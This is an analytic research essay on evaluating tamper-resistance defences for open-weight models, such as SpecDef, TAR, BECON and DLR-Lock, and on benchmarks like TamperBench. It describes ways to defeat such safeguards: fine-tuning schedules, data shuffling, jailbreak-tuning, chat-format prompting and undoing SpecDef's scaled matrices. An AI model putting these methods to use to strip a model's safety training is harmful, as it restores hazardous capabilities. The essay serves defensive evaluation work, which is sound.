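No benchmark score moves by more than one point, and more rise than fall. Nothing in SpecDef should improve a model's science or general knowledge, so these changes are probably noise from rounding and from the tests themselves. They also don't tend to grow with α, even though the largest multiplier is a million times the smallest.

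SpecDef involves no training and preserves the model's function except for small numerical errors, so it avoids the conflict between harmful and benign gradients. By comparison, TAR lowered MMLU accuracy by 20.6 points in the experiment by Kuo and colleagues. Scaling all 48 matrices in Stable Diffusion with SpecDef took about 20 seconds, while applying IMMA took nearly six minutes.

The released model's behaviour therefore gives a defender little reason to choose a multiplier near the threshold, where some attacks succeed and others become faster. A multiplier far above the threshold gives the same benchmark scores and makes training diverge much more consistently.

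## What the divergence signal misses

The only evidence for almost every success in the SpecDef experiments is that the attacked model's perplexity on samples of Wikipedia text doubled. This test gives only a yes or no, and it uses encyclopaedia prose, whereas the attacker wants answers to biology questions or harmful requests.

Rosati and colleagues had practical reasons for this rule. They count a broken model as a failed attack, unlike in problems where an adversary gains by breaking the model. They also needed a quick check on fluency, because their harmfulness classifier is unreliable on broken text.

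### What one extra bit per token can mean

The extra 0.69 nats, or one bit, per token is an average, so very different kinds of damage can produce it. One model might halve the probability of every token. Another might leave 90% of tokens unchanged and make the other 10% a thousand times less likely, which also adds 0.1 × ln 1,000 ≈ 0.69 nats. The first model could still write much the same text as before, because a word whose probability falls from 0.8 to 0.4 is often still the most likely next word. The second might write normally except for getting names or numbers wrong.

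Some SpecDef runs passed the divergence threshold while the model was still good at the attacker's task. In the relearning attack with the optimiser Muon, at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ and with α at 10,000, all three seeds diverged after an average of 83 steps. By then, the average score on hazardous biology questions had risen from the unlearned model's 0.204 to 0.48. An ordinary Llama model scored 0.482 before any attack, so the attack had restored about as much as unlearning had removed. Rosati's group still marks the result as a full defence. A model in this state may write poor prose, but it might still be useful to someone who needs only short answers.

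The group also applied SpecDef to a Llama model with no unlearning, which scored 0.51 on the same questions. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and the multiplier α at 2,500, all three seeds diverged, but the average score was still 0.43. Guessing would score 0.25, so the model had kept about two-thirds of its margin over guessing. With α at 1,000,000, the average fell to between 0.20 and 0.26 at every learning rate. A doubling of perplexity therefore coincided with the loss of the tested ability at very large multipliers, but sometimes came much earlier than that loss at moderate ones.

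The divergence signal can also miss a loss of knowledge. Suppose 5% of the tokens in a text depend on specialist knowledge, and training makes each of them 20 times less likely. The average loss rises by 0.05 × ln 20 ≈ 0.15 nats, and perplexity by only 16%. The run would count as intact, although the model might score near chance on the MMLU subjects that require this knowledge.

MMLU can miss large losses too. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) tested a published TAR model on a wider range of tasks than its developers had used. Its MMLU accuracy was 55.0%, compared with 65.7% for the undefended model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 74.4% to 4.8%, and on a coding test from 54.7% to 21.1%. The model's answers to many of these problems were nonsense. MMLU is multiple choice, so a model may be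 able to pick the right letter even if it can no longer write out a solution.

A relative threshold also complicates comparisons between defences. If an undefended model starts with a perplexity of 8, its run stops at 16. If a defence has damaged the model and raised its starting perplexity to 12, the run continues to 24, so the model can become much worse before the run counts as diverged. SpecDef leaves the starting perplexity almost unchanged, so this affects comparisons with other defences more than it affects SpecDef's own results.

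### The loss can rise before it falls

Research on large learning rates shows that the loss sometimes rises sharply at first and then falls well below its starting value. This casts doubt on Rosati and colleagues' argument that once a model's perplexity has doubled, further training would only make it worse.

In the simplest theory of gradient descent, the loss has a fixed curvature λ, and each step multiplies the error by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate. The error shrinks if η is below 2/λ and grows without limit if η is larger. Nguyen and colleagues derive a similar limit by assuming fixed bounds on the curvature. But in a real network, the curvature changes as the weights change.

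Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), in *The large learning rate phase of deep learning*, studied training with a learning rate η somewhat above 2/λ₀, where λ₀ is the curvature at the start. The loss first grows rapidly, and the large steps carry the weights to a region of lower curvature. Once the curvature drops below 2/η, the same learning rate is stable and the loss falls. The researchers call this the catapult effect.

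They derive it from a very small network with n hidden units and one training example, for which the correct output is zero. If the network's output at step t is fₜ, the loss is fₜ²/2, and the output and curvature change as follows:

fₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλₜ + η²fₜ²/n) fₜ

λₜ₊₁ = λₜ + (ηfₜ²/n)(ηλₜ − 4)

As long as ηλₜ is below 4, the last bracket is negative and the curvature falls. It falls faster when the output, and therefore the loss, is large. With n = 100, f₀ = 1, λ₀ = 1 and η = 3, the equations give these values:

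| Step | Loss | Curvature |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.97 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 2.44 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.07 |

The loss has at least doubled by step 1, but by step 4 it is about 3% of its starting value. Someone who stopped training when the loss doubled would wrongly conclude that the network could not learn at this learning rate.

For this network, recovery is possible up to a learning rate of 4/λ₀. Above that, the curvature grows along with the loss, and training really does diverge. In experiments with larger networks using ReLU, a common non-linearity, the upper limit was about 12/λ₀, so the rates that allow recovery span a factor of about six. Lewkowycz and colleagues expect the effect to take place within roughly the first 100 steps in practical networks, but many SpecDef runs ended at step 10.

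How far this applies to language models is uncertain. The 2020 experiments used plain stochastic gradient descent and a squared-error loss, whereas the SpecDef attacks mostly use AdamW and the next-token loss. *Implicit bias of deep linear networks in the large learning rate phase* (2020) reports a catapult effect only for networks without non-linearities, though it uses logistic loss, which is closer to a language model's loss.

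Even if the attacker's training loss recovered, the model's general ability might not. *Les Houches Lectures on Deep Learning at Large & Infinite Width* (2023) describes the catapult as a move to a different region of the loss landscape. This move does no harm to a network trained from scratch, but a pretrained model could lose much of the general ability that makes it useful to the attacker.

The narrow range of rates also suggests that temporary spikes don't explain SpecDef's strongest results. If curvature grows in proportion to α, a tenfold increase in α is enough to move any learning rate across the whole range. Every AdamW relearning run had already diverged at α = 2,500, so runs at α = 1,000,000 are probably far past the point of recovery. Recovery is more plausible near the threshold, where seeds gave mixed results. Continuing some of those runs for another few hundred steps would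 test this and take little compute.

Qi and colleagues found a misleading early loss spike in two of the TAR developers' own attacks on a language model with that defence. The gradients became extremely large in the first few steps, and the researchers suspected that the resulting updates had damaged the model. When they increased the learning rate more gradually at the start and reduced it later, most of the spike disappeared, the loss fell smoothly, and the hazardous knowledge came back more reliably. Part of TAR's apparent resistance therefore came from an unstable start to training, which an attacker can avoid.

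The SpecDef attacks raise the learning rate gradually. In the relearning attack, it rises over the first 10% of the 510 steps, so a run that ends at step 10 has used at most about a fifth of its nominal rate. Large multipliers therefore break training even at rates well below those in the tables, which strengthens the evidence for the defence at those settings.

### What one mark can hide

Rosati's group checks the model only every ten steps, so a model that became harmful at step 6 and broke at step 9 would appear in the results only as a divergence at step 10. An attacker could save a copy after every step and keep the one from step 6. The model seems unlikely to become harmful before it breaks when α is so large that the first few updates break it, but the experiments can't rule this out at moderate values of α.

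Each harmfulness score also comes from only 64 answers. A model that gives harmful answers to exactly half of all such questions has about a 5% chance of exceeding the 60% target at any one check, so a run with many checks is more likely to stop early by luck.

The researchers accepted a classifier that sometimes flags gibberish as harmful because a larger, more reliable one would have made frequent testing too slow. Reading a high harmfulness score as a sign of collapse is reasonable for a single run whose perplexity has doubled, but not for an average of three runs when perhaps only one diverged.

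The harmful fine-tuning attack at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ with α at 1,000 shows the problem. Its three runs averaged 33 steps and a score of 0.674, marked with a single dagger. The scores have a standard deviation of only 0.044, so all three must be above 0.61, past the 60% target. At least one run had not doubled its perplexity, and it was a successful attack by the researchers' criteria. The reported step counts fit runs of 20, 30 and 50 steps, so it succeeded within about 50 steps.

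A double dagger is clearer, but it still rests on only three runs. If a fifth of an attacker's attempts would succeed, three attempts would all fail about half the time (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). The results for α = 1,000,000 are stronger evidence, because all 15 runs across the five learning rates diverged in each of the two attacks on Llama. At the same success rate, 15 independent attempts would all fail only 3.5% of the time. The runs are not fully independent, however, because each seed uses the same scaled matrices at every learning rate.

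Much of this ambiguity would disappear if the tables listed the final perplexity and harmfulness of each of the three runs. Readers could then count the working harmful models.

### Attackers outside the test

A divergence result covers only the kinds of training the researchers tried. Qi and colleagues repeated published attacks on the developers' released RepNoise and TAR models and found that small changes in the procedure could reverse the conclusion.

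In some cases, changing the order of the training data was enough to defeat a defence. The original RepNoise test did not shuffle its data, so it gave the same result every time. Qi's group shuffled the data and ran each attack five times. At the two higher learning rates, the most harmful run was almost as harmful as an attack on the undefended model. The group also repeated three of the TAR developers' own attacks. Two of these had reportedly left accuracy on hazardous biology questions near the level of guessing. For each of the three attacks, the most successful of five runs scored above 60%, close to the undefended model. In *Exploring Fine-Tuning Techniques for Removing Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Zhang (2025) also found that the same attack on TAR succeeded from some initialisations and failed from others.

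With the same data and settings, fine-tuning with a widely used Hugging Face trainer broke both defences more reliably than fine-tuning with the code that accompanied the original papers. Attacks on TAR did not need hazardous text, since fine-tuning on the harmless biology texts that TAR's developers had used as retain data also brought back most of the hazardous knowledge.

The format of the questions also changed the result for the first published TAR model. It scored about 25% on the hazardous questions in the standard test, which compares the probabilities of the four answer letters. Qi's group then put the questions in Llama's usual chat format and had GPT-4o or human readers identify the chosen letter in each written answer. The model scored above 45% this way, without any training. The developers later corrected its vulnerability to prompts.

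Given these results, averages over seeds are a poor guide to security, because an attacker can keep the best of several runs. They are more useful for assessing accidents, such as when a company fine-tunes a model once and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Rosati and colleagues make a similar distinction, presenting SpecDef as effective when nobody is actively trying to defeat it. They prove that a sufficiently informed attacker can restore normal training, and that the work required grows linearly with model size.

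Qi and colleagues recommend that developers state exactly which attacks a defence resists. They compare this to the rating of safes, where a TL-15 label means a safe withstood an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes. A comparable claim for SpecDef would specify the optimiser, the range of learning rates, the number of steps and the number of runs. It would also have to exclude attacks that don't involve training the model, since *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards against fine-tuning remain weak against manipulated prompts and internal representations.

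### Measuring the damage by degrees

A more informative test would measure how much ability the attacked model has lost, most directly by running the same benchmarks before and after the attack. Rosati's group reports MMLU and other benchmark scores for the released SpecDef model, but relies on perplexity after the attack. Running MMLU every ten steps would be slow, but the researchers could test only the final model from each run. Including a task that requires extended writing would catch losses like TAR's on mathematics.

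KL divergence offers a finer measure of change. Let p be the original model's probabilities for the next token and q those of the attacked model. On text sampled from the original model, the expected increase in loss is

E[−ln q(x)] − E[−ln p(x)] = KL(p‖q)

If perplexity on the model's own writing doubled, the average KL divergence would therefore be 0.69 nats per token. This correspondence is only approximate for the Wikipedia text, because people wrote it. An increase in loss on some tokens can also cancel a decrease on others, while KL divergence is never negative, so it can't cancel in this way.

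KL divergence measures how much a model has changed, but not whether it has become worse. Training a model to write in a new style would increase it, and so would correcting the model's mistakes. It is most useful when measured on harmless text and alongside a benchmark. If the original and fine-tuned models give almost the same predictions on that text, the attack has probably left general ability intact. If the predictions differ greatly, only a test of ability can show whether the change did any damage.

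Researchers can also measure the fluency of the attacked model's output. Qi's group did this for TAR before any attack, by asking 100 harmless biology questions and using GPT-2 to calculate the perplexity of the answers. It was 3.8 for the undefended model and 16.4 for the corrected TAR model. This measure is closer to what a user would notice than perplexity on Wikipedia is. It needs a check for repetition, because a model that keeps repeating one word is very predictable and may get a low perplexity.

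The attacker's effort has to be measured separately. Step counts are convenient, but the work per step varies widely. The SpecDef relearning attack uses six examples per step, so 510 steps process 3,060 examples. Several of the TAR attacks that Qi's group repeated use 64 examples per step for 1,000 steps, or 64,000 examples, which is about twice as many steps but about 21 times as many examples. Computing time per step also depends on the length of the examples and the size of the model.

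A fair estimate would add up the computing time of all the runs an attacker needs to obtain one satisfactory model, including failed runs, and compare it with the computing time for the same search on an undefended model. An evaluator cannot infer the attacker's total on the defended model from the number of steps before a collapse.

### Harmfulness at a fixed level of ability

In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues search over training settings for each model and type of attack, usually in 40 trials, and report the most harmful result within their 10% limit on MMLU-Pro accuracy loss. This reflects the attacker's position better than a divergence count, because an attacker can discard broken models and keep the best working one.

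The researchers measure harmfulness with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 on whether it complies with a harmful request and how specific and convincing it is. Gibberish should score poorly, but the search still needs the limit on how much ability the model can lose. When the researchers removed that limit and searched only for the highest harmfulness, the winning attack on Qwen3-8B reduced the model's MMLU-Pro accuracy from 59% to 18%. The model scored as very harmful on StrongREJECT, but it had lost most of the knowledge that would make its help dangerous.

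With the 10% limit in place, the most harmful attack on each of the 21 models still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness. The attacks included fine-tuning on harmful and harmless data, jailbreak-tuning and direct manipulation of internal representations. Jailbreak-tuning combines fine-tuning with prompts designed to get round refusals, and one version of it was the most harmful attack on 14 of the 21. Its average score was 0.84, compared with 0.82 for full fine-tuning on harmful data and 0.81 for LoRA.

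Five of the 21 models were published versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with defences. Of these defences, TAR gave the clearest improvement, lowering the worst score from 0.88 to 0.76. But the TAR model's MMLU-Pro accuracy was about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% without the defence. Eight percentage points of this loss came from failing to follow the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers. Reporting accuracy alongside the worst score shows that the small gain in resistance came with a large loss of utility.

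The researchers also trained seven defences themselves on three base models. One was SDD, whose developers had found that a model trained with it collapsed under harmful fine-tuning. In TamperBench, SDD's average harmfulness under malicious attacks was within 0.04 of the undefended model's on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, even though only attacks that preserved ability counted. So although SDD had collapsed under one attack, a search still found settings that produced a working harmful model. The researchers used the default settings from each defence's original paper, so better-tuned versions might have done somewhat better.

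A graded score can also reveal a partial benefit. Hossain's group tested Booster, a defence that tries to weaken the effect of harmful training steps, against a limited attack with at most 64 steps and 2% harmful data. When the researchers tuned Booster for this attack, it reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength attack, harmfulness was still at least 0.82. A pass-or-fail verdict would depend entirely on which attack the researchers chose. The two scores show that Booster might help against accidents and weak attacks but not against a determined attacker.

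TamperBench still uses a threshold for general ability, and the choice of threshold affects its results. Raising the permitted loss from 10% to 20% increased harmfulness further, especially for two of the smaller Qwen models. TamperBench calculates MMLU-Pro accuracy from 560 questions, so a model's score of 45% has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The 10% limit allows that model to lose only 4.5 points, so chance may decide some borderline cases. Reporting the highest harmfulness at several levels of lost ability would show how sensitive the results are to the threshold.

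The limit is also relative to each model's own score before tampering. The TAR model scores 18%, so an attack on it has to preserve only 90% of that, or about 16%. A model with that score is little use to an attacker who could download the ordinary Llama model. Comparing attacked models with the best unprotected alternative would give a better estimate of what the attacker gains. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) argues for evaluating open-weight models both with and without adversarial pressure, which would provide some of the data for this comparison.

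TamperBench's published results don't include SpecDef. SpecDef's sharp threshold makes it a good candidate for a search over training settings, because most settings may produce broken models while a few produce useful ones. An invented example shows how this could reverse the ranking of two defences. Suppose an undefended model scores 65% on MMLU and an attacker tries ten training settings against each defence.

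| Invented results | Number of runs | Perplexity relative to start | MMLU after attack | Harmfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence A | 9 | × 4.0 | 27% | 0.05 |
| | 1 | × 1.3 | 62% | 0.80 |
| Defence B | 2 | × 2.5 | 40% | 0.10 |
| | 8 | × 1.4 | 60% | 0.25 |

By the doubling rule, defence A is much better than defence B, because nine of A's ten runs diverge and only two of B's do. Under TamperBench's rule, a model is usable only if it keeps at least 90% of its original MMLU score, which here means scoring at least 58.5%. By that rule B is much better, because the most harmful usable model has a harmfulness score of 0.80 under A and 0.25 under B. If each run costs $10, an attacker can get a harmful and capable model for $100 under A, but nothing comparable under B.

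Averaging a graded measure would not have corrected the ranking, because the average counts every run and the attacker keeps only the one that worked. The average MMLU score after the attack is 30.5% for defence A and 56% for defence B, so A still appears to do more damage to the attacker's model.

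## What legitimate users lose, and attempts to spare them

A company that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own documents uses the same optimisers as an attacker, and often similar learning rates. If SpecDef makes training diverge at every rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the company is unlikely to find a rate that works either. A diverging run is therefore evidence that the defence would stop harmless users as well as attackers.

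### SpecDef blocks harmless training as well

Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that SpecDef "prevents training on all distributions", meaning all kinds of training data. They derive a lower bound on the loss's sharpest curvature, and this bound is a product that includes the largest singular value of the scaled weight matrix. The training data affect the other factors but not this one, so a large α raises the bound whether the data are harmful or benign.

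The Van Gogh attack was ordinary fine-tuning, since an illustrator might well train an image generator on Van Gogh's paintings, which are long out of copyright. With a large enough α, the illustrator's generator would produce only black pictures.

SpecDef's nearly unchanged benchmark scores don't capture this loss, because they come from the defended model before any fine-tuning. To measure it, researchers would have to fine-tune the defended and undefended models on the same harmless tasks at each value of α.

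Such a test is unlikely to find a value of α that stops attackers and spares everyone else, because the algorithm doesn't use any information about which data are harmful. A small α would probably speed up harmless training, as it sped up several attacks, and a large α would make harmless training diverge.

People who understand the defence can remove it by multiplying each scaled matrix by the compensating matrix next to it, which restores the original. Rosati's group concedes that SpecDef is not secure against this, and they did not try to disguise the inserted matrices.

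Even if a developer disguised them, a user could split each scaled matrix into several matrices with smaller singular values. The group tried this on SmolLM2-360M, a small language model, after scaling all its layers. Restoring normal training required about four times as many parameters when α was 100,000 and about ten times when it was 10,000,000. At the larger value, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes, and the time per training step rose from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds.

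An attacker has a reason to learn these techniques, but a translator or a small business may see only that training fails and give up. The loss of trainability therefore mainly affects people with little expertise, most of whom are probably harmless.

Rosati and colleagues recommend SpecDef for settings without a determined adversary, for example to stop people from removing safeguards by accident. But those people are harmless users who want to fine-tune the model, and SpecDef would protect the safeguards by making their fine-tuning fail.

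Cooperative users have better options, such as WSR-Tune, which Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. It rewrites each weight matrix in new coordinates chosen from the model's activations on safety examples, then freezes the 10% of coefficients that matter most for safety and trains the rest. On Llama-2-7B, the average score for unsafe behaviour was 53.8 after ordinary fine-tuning, 34.0 when the researchers froze 10% of the original weights, and 14.7 with WSR-Tune. An attacker would not use it, but it reduces accidental loss of safety without blocking training.

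### Larger models that are hard to compress

SpecDef also increases the memory and computation needed to run a model. When Rosati's group scaled all the layers of SmolLM2-360M, the compensating matrices more than doubled its size. This affects everyone who runs the model, including people who never train it.

The increase is much smaller when a developer scales only a few matrices. A compensating matrix has one row and one column for each output of the matrix it corrects. In Llama-3.1-8B, an attention output matrix has 4,096 outputs, so correcting it takes about 17 million parameters, or 0.2% of the model. A gate matrix has 14,336 outputs, so correcting it takes about 206 million. Scaling five matrices, as in the main experiments, would add between well under 1% and about 13%, depending on which five the developer draws.

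Quantisation is a more serious problem. It stores each weight with fewer bits, and many people use it to run models on ordinary computers. An 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. Rosati and colleagues tried attacking SpecDef with quantisation and found that it immediately destroyed the model's numerical stability.

The cause is the wide range of sizes among the weights. With α at 10,000, the scaled matrix enlarges some activations 10,000 times, and the compensating matrix must multiply them by 0.0001 to restore them. If rounding changes that factor to 0.0011, the activations come out 11 times too large.

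For the developers, this result shows that an attacker can't escape the defence by quantising the model. It also suggests that harmless users can't compress the model in the usual way, although the experiment was about attackers. Users might avoid this by keeping the scaled and compensating matrices at full precision and compressing the rest. That would be practical for five matrices, but of little use if the developer had scaled every layer.

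### Making only the harmful task harder

*Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective* defines immunization in a way that protects harmless training. The condition number κ of a matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. When the Hessian of the loss has a large κ, the loss curves sharply in some directions and gently in others. The learning rate has to be low enough for the sharp directions, so training progresses slowly along the gentle ones.

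For a simple bowl-shaped loss and a suitable fixed learning rate, the squared distance to the solution after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. One step reaches the solution if κ is 1, but if κ is 100, the formula guarantees a 99% reduction only after about 460 steps.

The paper analyses a model in which a matrix θ turns each input into features. The attacker leaves θ alone and trains only a linear classifier on the features, a procedure called linear probing. If the rows of a matrix X are the training inputs, then K = XᵀX records how much they vary in each direction, and the Hessian of the classifier's loss is

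H(θ) = θᵀKθ

Let K_H come from the harmful data and K_P from the harmless data used in pretraining. The model counts as immunised if it meets three conditions:

- κ(θᵀK_Hθ) is much larger than κ(K_H), so that the harmful task is much harder to learn from the model's features than from the raw inputs.
- κ(θᵀK_Pθ) is no larger than κ(K_P), so that the harmless task has become no harder.
- The model still performs about as well as before on the harmless task.

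Suppose the inputs have two dimensions. The harmful data vary mostly along the first and the harmless data along the second, so that K_H = diag(100, 1) and K_P = diag(1, 100), where diag lists the entries on a matrix's diagonal. Both matrices have a condition number of 100. Let θ = diag(1, 0.1), which shrinks the second dimension to a tenth of its size.

| | Hessian before | κ before | Hessian after | κ after | Steps for a 99% reduction, after |
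|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful task | diag(100, 1) | 100 | diag(100, 0.01) | 10,000 | about 46,000 |
| Harmless task | diag(1, 100) | 100 | diag(1, 1) | 1 | 1 |

The same θ makes the harmful task 100 times slower by this formula and the harmless task much faster. At a learning rate of 1, training diverges only on the harmful task, where each step multiplies the error along the first dimension by 1 − 100 = −99. The harmless task reaches its solution in a single step. SpecDef can't make divergence selective in this way, because it raises the curvature for both tasks.

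The example works because the two datasets vary in different directions. If K_H were diag(2, 200), twice K_P, the harmful Hessian would be twice the harmless one for every θ, and their condition numbers would be equal. The paper likewise concludes that when the main directions of the two datasets line up, no θ can make one task as hard as possible and the other as easy as possible. Texts on virology and on biosecurity threats probably share many directions, so selectivity is likely to be weakest where a developer most needs it.

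The second condition also covers only one harmless task, the one used in pretraining. Users bring tasks the developer has never seen, and the definition does not protect users whose data resemble the harmful data.

An attacker can also easily undo the effect of θ in the two-dimensional example by dividing the second feature by 0.1. Adam does something similar automatically because it uses a separate step size for each weight. Undoing a deep network would be harder. The paper's theory covers only linear models, but in its experiments the method also slowed the harmful task on two kinds of deep image classifier, ResNet and ViT. The paper does not test language models.

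### BECON: adding plateaus

Nguyen and colleagues extended the idea to language models in a method called BECON. They argue that a large condition number is not enough to guarantee slow training, because the formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining error and training may go much faster than it suggests. In the example above, an attacker whose error lay entirely along the first dimension could remove it in one step at a learning rate of 0.01, even though κ is 10,000.

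BECON therefore also tries to place the released model on a plateau of the harmful loss, where the gradient is small. If the harmful gradient has length G, a descent step of length ρ lowers the harmful loss by about ρG, and BECON trains the model to make this reduction small. In plain gradient descent the step is also proportional to G, so the loss falls by about ηG² at a learning rate of η. Reducing G from 2 to 0.1 would then make the first step lower the loss by 400 times less. With Adam, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, the factor would be closer to 20. The theory behind BECON assumes plain gradient descent, but attackers normally use optimisers like Adam.

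To raise the condition number without computing the Hessian, the method splits a batch of harmful examples into small groups and computes each group's gradient. The lengths of the longest and shortest gradients roughly indicate the largest and smallest curvature, and training pushes these lengths further apart. The last part of the objective teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. No part of the objective involves harmless tasks, so any selectivity has to come from changing the loss only on harmful data.

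Nguyen's group attacked defended versions of Llama-2-7B by training LoRAs on purely harmful data from BeaverTails. The table shows the percentage of answers that a classifier labelled harmful after different numbers of passes through the data.

| Passes | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAR | 42.6 | 50.6 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 55.8 | 54.9 |
| RepNoise | 13.0 | 16.3 | 15.7 | 43.4 | 53.5 | 55.8 |
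| BECON | 1.0 | 3.4 | 27.5 | 50.2 | 50.5 | 52.5 |

BECON gave by far the best protection against short attacks, but RepNoise did better after 20 passes, and after 50 about half of the answers from the model BECON protected were harmful. The group describes BECON as still resisting at 75 and 100 passes, but by then it was only two to five points better than the other defences, which had plainly failed.

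Raising the learning rate had the same effect as training for longer. BECON's score was 1.0% at 10⁻⁵, 34.3% at 5 × 10⁻⁵ and 54.8% at 5 × 10⁻⁴. The researchers conclude that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it. Since attackers can choose the learning rate, they may be able to overcome the delay with little effort. BECON's plateaus may also be vulnerable to the attack that defeated RepNoise, in which the attacker used SpecDef with a small α to make a flat loss steeper.

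Harmless users lose much less than under SpecDef. The upper half of the table shows benchmark scores before fine-tuning, and the lower half shows accuracy after fine-tuning on each task.

| | Not immunised | BECON |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 45.7 | 45.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 38.9 | 42.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.3 | 71.7 |
| HellaSwag | 59.0 | 55.3 |
| Film reviews, after fine-tuning | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| News sorting, after fine-tuning | 84.1 | 88.5 |
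| School mathematics, after fine-tuning | 18.2 | 16.0 |

Losses of about four points on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag are noticeable, though far smaller than the MMLU loss from TAR. The model still learned all three harmless tasks. Some or all of the gap in mathematics score between it and the model without immunisation may come from safety training in general. In a separate experiment, a model with ordinary safety training reached only 12.2% on the same task after fine-tuning on clean data, compared with 16.0% for BECON.

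BECON also helped users whose data contained some harmful examples when a company did the fine-tuning for them. With 20% harmful data mixed into the mathematics problems, the model with ordinary safety training gave harmful answers to 23.9% of test prompts, compared with 3.7% for BECON, which was also more accurate. Most of the reduction came from the plateau term, which lowered the rate to 10.4% when it alone was added to ordinary safety training. Adding only the condition-number terms lowered it to 20.1%.

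These results make BECON a plausible safeguard against accidents and weak attacks that still allows harmless fine-tuning. Llama-2-7B, Gemma2-9B and Qwen2-7B were more accurate on all three tasks with BECON than with ordinary safety training, even when 20% of the data was harmful. But three tasks are a narrow test of trainability, and Nguyen and colleagues warn that BECON may protect less well against kinds of harm unlike those used in its training.

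### DLR-Lock: making all training expensive

A defence can also hinder all training, harmful or harmless, and try to spare only people who don't train the model. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method from Apple, called DLR-Lock. It exploits a difference in memory use between running a model and training it. A model that is only answering questions can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Training needs the activations again to compute gradients, so it must store or recompute them.

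DLR-Lock replaces each feed-forward block with a chain of about 140 thin layers that has roughly the same total number of parameters. In the version for Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, each thin layer compresses a token's 1,024 activations to 32 numbers, expands them again and adds the result to its input. Training must store about three vectors of length 1,024 for each thin layer, which comes to about 430,000 numbers per token for each chain. The original block needs only a few vectors of length 3,072.

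The developer first trains each chain to reproduce the outputs of the block it replaces, then trains all the chains together to match the original model's next-token probabilities, using KL divergence over the 1,000 most likely tokens.

An attacker can't avoid the overhead by freezing the chains or using LoRA, because the gradient still has to pass back through every thin layer. Recomputing the activations saves memory but increases the arithmetic by about a third. The researchers found no learning rate at which LoRA trained the locked model as well as it trained the original.

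**The resistance test measures what harmless users lose.** The researchers fine-tuned the locked and original models on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At 0.6 billion parameters, the locked model needed 4.8 times as many tokens to reach its best loss as the original needed to reach the same loss. Including the recomputed activations, it needed at least 6.4 times as much arithmetic. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the arithmetic increased by a factor of 13.3. Without optimised software, the smaller and larger locked models took 109 and 189 times as long to train as their originals. Neither locked model reached the best loss of its original.

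The result was similar when the researchers limited the data to one million tokens, which is closer to what a small company might have. The locked 0.6B model took about 25 times as long to reach its best loss on held-out text, and that loss was still about 0.12 nats higher.

The 1.7B experiment also shows that divergence can be temporary. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, the locked model's loss jumped to 5.8 in one run, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 330. Under a rule that stops training when perplexity doubles, this run would have counted as a successful defence. But the loss then recovered, and 10⁻⁴ was the best of the four rates tested for the locked model.

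Sakamoto and colleagues acknowledge that people who fine-tune for harmless purposes will pay more. A fixed multiplier may cost these users more than it costs attackers. Suppose an attack costs $20 and a hospital's fine-tuning project costs $5,000. If both become 6.4 times as expensive, the attacker pays an extra $108 and the hospital an extra $27,000. The measurements come from Wikipedia text, so the multiplier for removing refusals could be different, but it would have to be very large to make a $20 attack unaffordable.

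An attacker could also reverse the method by training ordinary feed-forward blocks to imitate the chains. The researchers estimate that this takes about as much compute as applying the lock. For the 0.6B model, that was 6.2 × 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, which a single H100 processor sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would finish in just over four hours. The actual time would be longer because thin layers use the hardware inefficiently, and larger models would take longer still. The attacker would also need text similar to the original training data. But one group could unlock the model and share it with others.

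**People who never train the model also lose something.** DLR-Lock aims to leave ordinary use unchanged, but it lowered MMLU accuracy from 40.3% to 36.8% on Qwen3-0.6B, from 55.4% to 48.5% on the 1.7B version and from 73.0% to 58.1% on the 8B version. The 8B drop is almost a third of the original model's margin over random guessing.

The researchers attribute the gap partly to using the same amount of distillation data at every size, and partly to not having Qwen's own training data. The losses were smaller when they locked models they had trained from scratch on data they controlled. Tripling the second stage of training also brought the 0.6B model's perplexity on Wikipedia text back to its original value. More training might close the gap in knowledge too, but perplexity alone isn't enough to tell.

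The chains also slow the model down, because each thin layer can't be computed until the one before it is finished. With specially written software on H100 processors, the locked 8B model took 1.22 times as long as the original to process prompts of 32,768 tokens, and 2.35 times as long for prompts of 1,024 tokens. Chains of 17 layers reduced the delay to between 2% and 9%, but they give weaker protection. Users with other hardware may have to write their own optimised software or accept a slower model.

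### How the methods compare

The table includes SEAM and TAR for comparison. The results come from different models and attacks, so they show what kind of loss each method causes but cannot be used to rank them.

| Method | Behaviour as released | Harmless fine-tuning | Running cost | Resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecDef, very large α | Benchmarks within 1 point | Blocked, according to its developers | More parameters; quantisation fails | Every language-model run diverged with AdamW; an informed user can undo it |
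| Condition-number immunisation | About the same, by definition | No harder on one chosen task | No added parameters | Slower harmful training in linear models and image classifiers |
| BECON | MMLU −0.5, ARC-Easy −4.6 | From −2.2 to +4.4 points on three tasks | No added parameters | 1% harmful answers after 5 passes, 50% after 50 |
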